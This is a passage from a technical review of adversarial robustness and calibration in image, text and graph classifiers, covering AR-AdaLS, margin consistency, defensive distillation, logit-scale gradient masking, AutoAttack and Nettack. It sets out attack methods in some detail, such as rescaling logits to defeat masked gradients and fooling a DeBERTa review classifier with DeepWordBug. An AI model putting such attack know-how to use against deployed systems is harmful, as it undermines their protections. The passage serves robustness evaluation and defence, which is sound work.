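Qin and colleagues sorted images by how easily they could be attacked, but they used networks whose scores they had not corrected and did not compare images with equal confidence. Their result therefore shows which images an ordinary network is overconfident on, but not whether the same score is less reliable for an easily attacked image than for a harder one.

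### Softer labels for easily attacked images

Qin and colleagues used the correlation to design a training method, AR-AdaLS. Ordinary label smoothing lowers the target for the true class by the same amount for every image, whereas AR-AdaLS lowers it more for images that are easy to attack:

1. Measure the attack distance of every training image, and split the images into ten equal groups.
2. Start with a target of 1 for the true class in every group.
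3. After each pass through the data, split the validation images into ten groups in the same way, and calculate confidence minus accuracy for each.
4. Multiply this difference by a fixed step size and subtract the result from the target of the matching training group.

Suppose the target for the most easily attacked group is 0.98 and the step size is 0.1. If the matching validation images have an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.70, the new target is 0.98 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.965. The other classes share the remaining 0.035 equally. If the validation group were underconfident, the target would rise instead, up to a maximum of 1.

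Sorting the training images by confidence would not work, because nearly all of them have a confidence close to 1 once the network has memorised them.

The table shows the ECE in percent. The last two columns are averages over many kinds of image corruption and come from experiments on different networks than the first two.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
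|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 1.69 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Sorting the images helped, because AR-AdaLS had a lower ECE in all four columns than the same method with a single group. But none of the eight methods in the main comparison sorted images by another measure of difficulty, so any reasonable way of finding hard or unusual images might work equally well.

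AR-AdaLS had a smaller advantage over temperature scaling in a separate test on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 18.2% to 14.0%. AR-AdaLS reached 13.2% when the researchers kept attacking the network throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. A version that needed less computation, because it measured the distances once on an ordinary network, reached 14.2%.

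AR-AdaLS also needed a change to work well with ensembles. When Qin and colleagues trained five networks separately with AR-AdaLS and averaged their predictions, the ECE on corrupted ImageNet images was 5.1%, higher than the 4.2% for an ensemble of ordinary networks. Setting the training targets from the confidence of the whole ensemble reduced the ECE to 4.0%.

### Comparing predictions with equal confidence

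Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, controlled for confidence, which Qin and colleagues' sorting did not do. They first calibrated their classifiers with temperature scaling. Then they attacked each image, measured the average change per pixel, and subtracted the change typical for predictions with the same confidence. The result, which they call the adversarial distance, can be calculated without labels and is negative for an image that is easier to flip than is typical at its confidence.

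They used it to look for mistakes in three two-class classifiers, each with a deliberate flaw:

- A classifier of cats and dogs had seen no black cats in training.
- A classifier of faces by gender had trained on colour photographs, but the test photographs were grey.
- A classifier of footwear had trained for 75 passes through the data, although 25 were enough.

The search covered only predictions of one chosen class with confidence above 0.65. It picked the 50 with the lowest adversarial distance from a random set of 2,000 such predictions, for a person to label. Bennette and colleagues divided the number of errors by the number expected from the confidence scores. For example, a calibrated classifier should make one error on average in 20 predictions with confidence 0.95, so four errors would give a ratio of 4.

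Over 1,000 repetitions, adversarial distance had the highest average ratio for all three classifiers. The cats-and-dogs classifier is the most informative case because it showed very little overconfidence on the test images. There, the ratio for adversarial distance was about 4 after 20 labels and still above 2 after 50. Random selection and three other search methods had ratios close to 1. Many of the errors were dogs with light fur or on a light background, which the classifier labeled as cats because its training data had no dark cats.

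This is direct evidence that attack distance can reveal errors that calibrated confidence scores do not. The error rate on light-coloured dogs was much higher than their scores implied, but better results elsewhere kept the overall calibration good. However, labelling the least confident predictions was a better way to find as many errors as possible. The 1,000 repetitions used the same three classifiers, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would work on others.

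Results for networks without such flaws are less encouraging. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh published a broad test of a related signal, the stability of predictions under the six mild changes they also use to certify images. They used the AUROC to measure how well each score separated correct from incorrect predictions. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so a useless score has an AUROC of 0.5.

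On clean images, a combined stability score did worse on average than plain confidence in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among predictions with confidence of at least 0.90, the share of changes that left the predicted class the same had an AUROC of 0.508. Kalita and Singh also compared images with similar logit margins, and among these, how far the logits moved under the changes predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

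They explain this by noting that stability depends on the original logits and on how far the changes move them. Stability can therefore add information beyond the original logits only if correct and incorrect predictions with the same logits tend to move by different amounts, and on clean images these amounts hardly differ.

By contrast, stability distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83 when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.37, which means that the attacked images usually had the higher confidence. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by looking for stable wrong predictions, although far fewer attacks then succeed. Stability also helped to find errors in images with added noise, but it did not help with kinds of corruption that the researchers had not used to fit the method.

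These results make it less likely that Qin and colleagues' correlation reflects much more than the logit margin in a network trained and tested on similar data. They do not refute the results of Bennette and colleagues, because mild changes are not the same as the shortest path to the decision boundary.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether a network's outputs can identify the inputs that are easy to attack, rather than using attacks to find unreliable scores. They call a network margin-consistent if the logit margin ranks all inputs in the same order as the input margin, which is an input's distance from the decision boundary.

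They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack limit, a detector can use a logit margin threshold to separate the inputs an attacker could flip from the rest.

An example with three inputs shows why:

| Input | Input margin | Logit margin, consistent network | Logit margin, inconsistent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.02 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0.05 | 6 | 2 |

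An attacker with a limit of 0.03 can flip A and B but not C. In the consistent network, flagging every input with a logit margin of 2 or less catches exactly A and B, but in the inconsistent network, any threshold high enough to flag B also flags C. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, so the practical question is how closely real networks come to this ideal.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They estimated the l-infinity input margin of each of the 10,000 test images with an attack that searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. To check these estimates, they calculated the share of test images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255. This share differed from the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, by an average of 1.3 percentage points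 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 means about 87% of pairs are in the same order. Thirty of the networks had correlations between 0.68 and 0.85 in the table of results (the maximum in the text is 0.86). For these networks, a threshold that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at a limit of 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the other images.

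The two exceptions had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43, and the same kind of threshold flagged about 83% of the images that were not vulnerable. Their developers had used training methods designed to enlarge input margins. One had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, among the highest in the study, so robustness does not guarantee margin consistency.

The features of these two networks still contained some of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small second network to predict the input margin from the features that enter the last layer, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had measured. This raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

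The correlations elsewhere are probably strong because adversarial training makes the earlier layers roughly preserve distances in the directions that lead to the boundary. If so, an input twice as far from the boundary as another is also about twice as far from it in feature space, and the logit margin roughly measures that feature-space distance. Ngnawé and colleagues proposed this hypothesis and supported it by finding that distances in feature space correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin.

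A Lipschitz bound does not guarantee that inputs farther from the decision boundary have larger logit margins, because it sets only an upper limit on the margin at each distance. If that limit is 10 times the distance, an input at distance 0.1 could have a margin of 0.9 and one at distance 0.2 could have a margin of 0.5.

### Why the result does not extend to ordinary networks

The theorem holds for any classifier, but the measurements cover only adversarially trained ones. Ngnawé and colleagues left out ordinary networks because attackers can flip almost all of their predictions within the usual limits, leaving hardly any robust inputs to separate from the vulnerable ones. A threshold that flagged every input would be almost perfectly accurate but wouldn't help the user tell which inputs are robust.

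The logit margin might still rank images by their input margins in an ordinary network, even though those input margins are tiny. Qin and colleagues' experiment suggests it does to some extent, since average confidence rose with attack distance. But an average over a thousand images can rise smoothly even if many pairs of images are in the wrong order. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that very long training could weaken margin consistency, because it pulls the features of all images in a class towards a single point and so shrinks the differences that carry information about distance.

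A model can also be margin-consistent whether or not it is well calibrated, because changing the temperature changes its confidence scores but keeps the logit margins in the same order. A vulnerable prediction is not necessarily wrong either, since inputs close to the boundary can be on the correct side of it.

### Whether adversarial training improves calibration

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, ran the largest early study to suggest that adversarial training reduces overconfidence. They collected 71 adversarially trained networks and trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture. The robust networks were generally less confident than the ordinary ones, and much less confident when they were wrong.

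Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence of the wrong predictions, not as the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy. Suppose an ordinary network is right on 95% of images, with an average confidence of 0.97 when it is right and 0.80 when it is wrong. Suppose also that a robust network is right on 85%, with average confidences of 0.70 and 0.45. The robust network is far less overconfident by their definition. But its overall average confidence is 0.66, almost 19 points below its accuracy, while the ordinary network's is about one point above its accuracy.

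They also report that the average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The first figure cannot be ordinary ECE. A network that is overconfident at every confidence level has an ECE no higher than its error rate, so an ECE of 0.67 would require it to be wrong on at least two thirds of the images. Their formula covers a family of measures, including the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any confidence level, which could be that high. They conclude that robust networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

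Other studies mostly find slightly worse calibration on clean images. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) compared training methods with small attack limits, and Chiron and colleagues tested a second method, CAAT, alongside the standard one. These are the ECEs on clean CIFAR-10 images, in percent:

| Study | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
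| *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, l2 limit | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| The same study, l-infinity limit | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Chiron and colleagues, standard method | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| The same study, CAAT | 4.7 | 8.3 |

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, tested 326 publicly available networks on ImageNet and found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error. It also compared 11 adversarially trained networks with ordinary versions. The adversarially trained networks kept 52% of their accuracy under attack, compared with 12% for the ordinary versions, but their calibration error was about a fifth higher. With so few pairs, the increase in calibration error could easily be due to chance. Hesse and colleagues note that earlier studies used fewer and older networks, which can lead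 to contradictory findings.

Some adversarially trained networks are underconfident rather than overconfident. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) found this in one network on clean CIFAR-10 images. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that adversarial training mainly corrects confident mistakes and neglects correct predictions whose confidence is too low.

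Both outcomes could occur because confidence tends to match training accuracy. Like strong augmentation, attacks make the training images harder than clean test images, which can leave the network underconfident. If the network trains until it has nearly memorised the attacked images, it can instead become overconfident on new ones. Consistent with this, *Soften to Defend* (2024) reports that ECE on attacked images rose rapidly as adversarial training continued, although calibration on clean images was better than after ordinary training.

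Grabinski and colleagues' findings have held up better for altered images. In the 2021 study of corruptions, ordinary training gave an ECE of 16.6% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, while l2 and l-infinity adversarial training gave 10.5% and 10.8%. In the 2021 study of generative capability, an ordinary classifier had an ECE of 49.6% on images altered by a single-step attack, and the robust classifier made far fewer overconfident predictions on them. However, Grabinski and colleagues found that on clean images, and under an attack unlike those used in training, confidence was about as good at revealing errors in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

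Confidence can also help defend against attacks. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele train the network to spread its scores evenly on attacked images and stay confident on clean ones. The system can then reject low-confidence inputs instead of having to classify them correctly. They illustrate the advantage with a problem with two cases, of probability p₀ and 1 − p₀. Ordinary adversarial training gets the rarer case wrong, even if half of the training inputs are clean, although a classifier with a lower error rate exists.

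Despite its name, the method is not designed to match confidence to accuracy on clean images. Networks that Qin and colleagues trained with it had almost the same ECE on CIFAR-10 as ordinarily trained networks (2.37% compared with 2.49%) and a higher ECE on CIFAR-100 (7.95% compared with 6.11%).

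## How the scale of the logits distorts robustness tests

Robust accuracy is measured by attacking the network, so a weak attack can overstate it. Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which almost vanishes when the logits are large. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no decision and no input margin, but it can make such an attack fail, so that the network looks robust. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are too small or misleading for the attack to find them.

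### Why large logits hide the gradient

The most popular attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back inside the attack limit if necessary, and repeats. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a formula for the gradient that is equivalent to

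gradient of the loss = Σ pᵢ × gradient of (zᵢ − z_y),

where y is the true class and the sum runs over all the other classes. The scores of those classes add up to 1 minus the true class's score, so the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. The table shows what happens when a two-class network with a logit margin of 2 has its logits multiplied:

| Logits multiplied by | Logit margin | 1 minus the true class's score | Gradient, relative to the original slope of the logit difference |
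|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁵ |

Larger logits also change faster as the input changes. The last column accounts for this effect, which is tiny compared with the exponential fall in the score.

PGD under an l-infinity limit uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient would not stop it if arithmetic were exact. But computer arithmetic is not exact, and *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies rounding and underflow as the two main sources of error. In the usual 32-bit format, a score rounds to exactly 1 once the logit margin exceeds about 17. The computed slope for the true class's logit is then zero, so the attack gets no signal to lower that logit. Underflow turns a number into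 zero when it is too small for the format, which in 32 bits means below about 10⁻⁴⁵ in magnitude. This would happen to every gradient entry in the last row of the table.

An attack based on softmax scores can fail even when the logits have their normal size. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), using 1,000 attacks. When the attack had to reach a randomly chosen class, the version based on the probability margin succeeded 44% of the time, while the one based on the logit margin always succeeded. Both margins are zero at the same boundary, but the softmax flattens the probability margin far from that boundary.

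### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of this kind of masking is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a high temperature T, such as 100.
2. Record the network's scores for the training images.
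3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce these scores, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

Papernot and colleagues hoped distillation would make the network less sensitive to small changes. They tested it with an attack that changes a few pixel values by a large amount. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother.

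The temperature change in step 4 offers a simpler explanation. A network training at T = 100 has to produce logits of 400, 200 and 100 to get the scores that logits of 4, 2 and 1 would give at T = 1. In use, the softmax no longer divides the logits by 100, so the confidence differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T inside the attack, along with two minor changes, raised its success rate on distilled MNIST networks to 96.4%, and the attack altered only 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, although the comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to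 distilled networks.

The original attack also had a version that used the logits directly, which avoided the vanishing gradients but failed for another reason. It weighted changes in all logits equally, even for classes whose scores were practically zero and would stay there. It could therefore reject a useful pixel because changing it also raised an irrelevant logit. Distillation made this problem worse by enlarging all the logits.

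A month later, Carlini and Wagner published a stronger attack based on the logit margin. It succeeded on every image they tried against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, under each of three distance measures. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between the temperature and the average l2 change the attack needed. They concluded that distillation adds almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, however, the average l2 change was 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for the ordinary one, so distillation may have had some real effect there.

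Carlini and Wagner also tested a distilled network without using its gradients. They created adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on the distilled one. When they required the wrong class's logit to lead by 40 on the first network, all of the examples also fooled the second. Between two ordinary networks, a lead of 20 was enough for nearly all of the examples to transfer.

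Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the single-step fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner found that it still worked against this method after they divided the logits by T, but they could not explain why. The defence is still insecure, because an attacker can use a better method. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original version and proposes a variant.

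### Losses that ignore the scale

Croce and Hein isolated the effect of scale in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and co-authors. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran the same PGD attack on 1,000 images each time, with an l-infinity limit of 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

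On the full test set, the network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. An attack using cross-entropy on the original logits reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while a combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.22%. The network's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, so they had not made the mistake of relying on the first attack.

An attacker can also use a loss that depends less on scale. The logit-margin loss is the largest wrong logit minus the true class's logit. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) divides this by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the first class is the true one, the running example gives:

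| Loss | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 104, 102, 101 | Logits 40, 20, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.000000002 |
| Logit-margin loss | −2 | −2 | −20 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Adding a constant to all the logits changes none of the three losses, but multiplying them by a positive constant leaves only the ratio unchanged. The ratio requires at least three classes. The logit-margin loss grows in proportion to the logits, so the direction of its gradient does not change, and only an extreme factor would cause numerical problems.

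Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks. They used PGD with a fixed step size and their own Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point found so far. These are the average robust accuracies in percent, where a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Loss | Best fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
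| Logit-margin loss | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing cross-entropy. The other two losses had similar averages, but on individual networks the logit-margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than the ratio loss and never more than 5 points better. For networks trained to resist l2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

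AutoAttack, the test suite that Croce and Hein built from this work, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using a form of the ratio that pushes the prediction toward a chosen class. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

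Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of 49 networks, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. One network had an accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and zero under the attack that used the difference of logits ratio. Croce and Hein do not say how much of that gap came from the scale of the logits.

Gradient masking has other causes that rescaling cannot fix. The outputs of one of the networks jumped abruptly as the input changed, so its gradients were of little use with any loss. Its accuracy was 32.34% under the ratio attack, but 20.44% under Square Attack and 8.0% in a longer Square Attack run on 500 images.

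### An illusion of robustness in text classifiers

Attacks on text replace words or alter letters. They typically rank words by how much each affects the classifier's scores, then change the most influential ones first. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan et al., 2024) shows that extreme confidence disrupts this search. If the classifier's confidence is always almost exactly 1, removing a word hardly changes it, and the ranking becomes unreliable. In one test, the rankings from an ordinary classifier and an extremely overconfident copy had a correlation of only 0.28.

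The table shows results for a DeBERTa language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attack, DeepWordBug, alters letters within words. In the last column, the attacker fits a temperature to labelled reviews, searches for adversarial text on the rescaled classifier, and then uses that text on the original classifier. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Average confidence | Accuracy under attack | After temperature adjustment |
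|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.08 | 20.11 | 20.05 |
| The same, with a very low temperature | 99.98 | 65.60 | 21.64 |
| The same, with a very high temperature | 50.00 | 32.18 | 31.52 |
| Training with gradient normalisation | 99.96 | 59.10 | 21.11 |
| Adversarial training | 97.56 | 26.05 | 26.10 |
| Adversarial training with gradient normalisation | 99.96 | 67.02 | 25.74 |

The classifier with a very low temperature seemed three times as robust as the ordinary one, although the two classifiers made the same prediction as each other for every text. Adjusting the temperature removed almost all of the apparent gain. The adjustment failed for the underconfident classifier because the fitting procedure did not find a suitable temperature and left the average confidence at 50%. When Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature that made the attack most effective, accuracy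 fell to 21.98%.

Developers can create this illusion of robustness by accident. Gradient normalisation rescales every training step to the same length. It probably makes classifiers overconfident because the steps no longer shrink as the training loss approaches zero, so the logits keep growing. Adversarial training without gradient normalisation gave a smaller gain of about 6 points, which remained after the temperature adjustment.

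Ordinary overconfidence did not have this effect. The first classifier in the table was right on 88.96% of unaltered reviews and was about 8 points too confident, but adjusting its temperature barely changed its accuracy under attack.

Testing with adversarial examples from another model revealed less here than it had for defensive distillation. One overconfident classifier was 66.73% accurate under direct attack and 48.53% accurate on adversarial text made for the ordinary classifier. Temperature adjustment reduced its accuracy to 22.89%.

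Raina and colleagues also found that training at a high temperature might make classifiers genuinely more robust. They trained at T = 200 with gradient normalisation and let the attacker adjust the temperature afterwards. Accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose from 21.11% to 35.18%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one percentage point. On Twitter messages labelled with six emotions, where they used T = 20, the gain was negligible (8.32% to 8.45%).

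One suggested explanation for the gain in robustness is that training at a high temperature pushes the logits further apart, so an attacker has to change them more. That cannot be the whole explanation, since multiplying the logits by a constant greater than one also pushes them apart without making any input harder to attack. Some of the gain could also come from gradient masking that the temperature adjustment didn't remove, because these tests used the simple temperature fit rather than the stronger search.

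### When the logits are too small

Small logits can also mislead an attack. Geometry-aware adversarial training gives more weight to training images that PGD can flip in few steps. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, tested it by multiplying the logits by 10 during the attack. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

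| Training method | PGD, original logits | PGD, logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 |
| Geometry-aware adversarial training | 53.76 | 43.89 |

With the original logits, the geometry-aware network appeared 7 points more robust than the other two. When each network is judged by the stronger of the two attacks, the geometry-aware network is about 3 points less robust than the others. For the other two, the original scale gave the strongest attack of any scale tried between 0.01 and 100.

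Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits restores the missing gradient and cite Croce and Hein's experiment, but that experiment *divided* the logits. The gradient formula suggests a likelier explanation for the effect of multiplying them. Suppose there are ten classes, and the true one has a logit of 1, the runner-up 0.8 and the other eight 0. The runner-up then gets only 22% of the total weight in the gradient, and most of the weight goes to classes the attack is unlikely to reach. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the runner-up's share to 99.7%.

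### Testing practice since 2025

Yu and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the de facto standard for measuring robustness, but note that it takes a lot of computation and can still overestimate the robustness of some defences, such as ensembles. Their alternative keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits at every step of the attack. An earlier version of the method, MIFPE, divides the logits by the current logit margin, so the rescaled margin is always 1. This corrects logits that are too large or too small.

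The 2025 version chooses the rescaled margin t that minimises the worst-case relative rounding error. With two classes, this means maximising t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t = 1.28. The earlier choice of t = 1 was nearly optimal in that case, giving 97% of the maximum, whereas at t = 20 the value is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Yu and colleagues report that the new version beats cross-entropy, the logit-margin loss, the ratio and MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

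Not every recent study takes such precautions. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained image classifiers at high temperatures, then used and attacked them at a temperature of 1, as in defensive distillation. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, in percent, with both attacks limited to an l-infinity distance of 8/255:

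| Training temperature | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 50 | 94.92 | 93.04 | 36.13 |

Xuan and colleagues interpret the PGD results as a real gain in robustness. They set the attack temperature to 1 to avoid weakening the gradients, but that setting makes the gradients vanish in a network trained at T = 50. The second attack, which had the same perturbation limit, reduced accuracy at T = 50 to 36.13%. The robust accuracy can be no higher than that, so PGD overstated it by at least 57 points. The jump in PGD accuracy between T = 10 and T = 30 also looks more like a numerical threshold than a change in the input margins, since accuracy under the second attack changed by less than 4 points.

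The rise from 19.19% to 36.13% in the share of images that withstood Carlini and Wagner's attack is weak evidence of a real gain in robustness. At T = 1, PGD flipped every image, including the 19.19% on which Carlini and Wagner's attack had failed, so their attack misses some adversarial examples. Dividing the logits by the training temperature during the PGD attack would be a simple way to check how much of the gain is real.

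## How attacks on graph neural networks use the decision margin

An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker can't alter a graph in many tiny steps, as PGD does with an image. Nettack, the attack that Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, calculates how much each possible change would reduce one node's logit margin and makes the change that reduces it most. Attacks on a whole graph must divide a limited number of edge changes among thousands of nodes, so they use the margin to estimate which nodes' predicted classes would take the fewest changes to flip.

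### Nettack

Nettack plans its changes on a simplified copy of a two-layer GCN, without the ReLU units between the layers. The two rounds of averaging and the two sets of learned weights then combine, and the logits of all nodes are

Z = Â²XW.

X contains the nodes' features and W the combined weights. Each row of Â² lists how much every node within two steps of a given node contributes to that node's output. Adding or removing an edge changes only Â².

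Nettack tries to maximise the log-probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the current class. Each log-probability is the class's logit minus the same normalising term, ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so the term cancels and leaves the difference between the two logits. Nettack therefore never computes a softmax, and the scale of the logits, which can make an attack on an image classifier fail, does not affect which change it selects.

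The search has three steps:

1. List every edge and feature change that would be hard to notice.
2. Calculate the target's logit difference after each one.
3. Make the change with the best result, and repeat until the budget runs out.

An edge change counts as hard to notice only if it leaves the distribution of neighbour counts across the graph almost unchanged. A new feature, such as a word in a paper, must tend to occur with the words already there.

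In each of five runs, Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 correctly classified nodes: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 chosen at random. The budget for each target was its number of neighbours plus two. They then retrained the GCN on the altered graph, which makes the attack harder. The table shows the percentage of targets that the GCN still classified correctly, meaning that the true class kept a positive margin. Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation networks, and Polblogs is a network of political blogs.

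| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Random edges to nodes of other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| Gradient method | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| Nettack | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Nettack, altering only five neighbours of the target | 67 | 62 | 86 |

A large margin gave little protection against the attack. If 1% of all targets on Cora-ML withstood it, at most about 4% of the targets with the largest margins did, because those nodes made up a quarter of all targets. The gradient method was weaker because a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change in an edge's weight, while the attacker has to add or remove the whole edge. In some cases the predicted effect had the wrong sign.

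Zügner and colleagues also grouped the targets by their number of neighbours. These are again the percentages classified correctly:

| Neighbours | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–100 | Over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.8 | 82.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nettack | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

In the table, nodes with many neighbours seem only slightly harder to flip. This understates how much neighbours help a node withstand a fixed number of changes, because Nettack's budget grew with the number of neighbours. It could make at most seven changes for a target in the first group and more than 100 for one in the last.

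### One edge budget for many nodes

Geisler and colleagues study an attacker who may change, say, 1% of all the edges in a graph and wants to cause as many errors as possible. Their attacks raise a loss averaged over the nodes, so the shape of the loss determines where the budget goes. They compare several losses, including these four:

- **Cross-entropy** is the usual training loss.
- **The Carlini-Wagner loss** is the logit-margin loss from the previous section, but never more than zero.
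- **Masked cross-entropy** averages the cross-entropy over only the nodes that are still correctly classified.
- **The tanh margin** applies the function tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, to the logit-margin loss.

For two classes, the table shows how fast each loss rises as the attacker reduces a node's margin. A node with a negative margin is already misclassified.

| Margin of the true class | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
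|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy gains most from nodes that are already misclassified. In some experiments with small budgets, the loss kept rising while accuracy recovered almost to its original level. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the attacker gains nothing from misclassified nodes but gains equally from every correctly classified one, so it may use the whole budget on nodes classified with high confidence without changing any of their predictions.

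Geisler and colleagues therefore argue that the loss should not reward pushing a misclassified node further past the boundary, and that it should reward changes to correctly classified nodes more the closer they are to the boundary. They prove that attacking nodes in the order set by such a loss causes the most errors possible if the nodes' neighbourhoods don't overlap and the number of edges needed to misclassify a node depends only on its margin. Under these assumptions, replacing a node in any attack plan with one that has a smaller margin never requires more edges.

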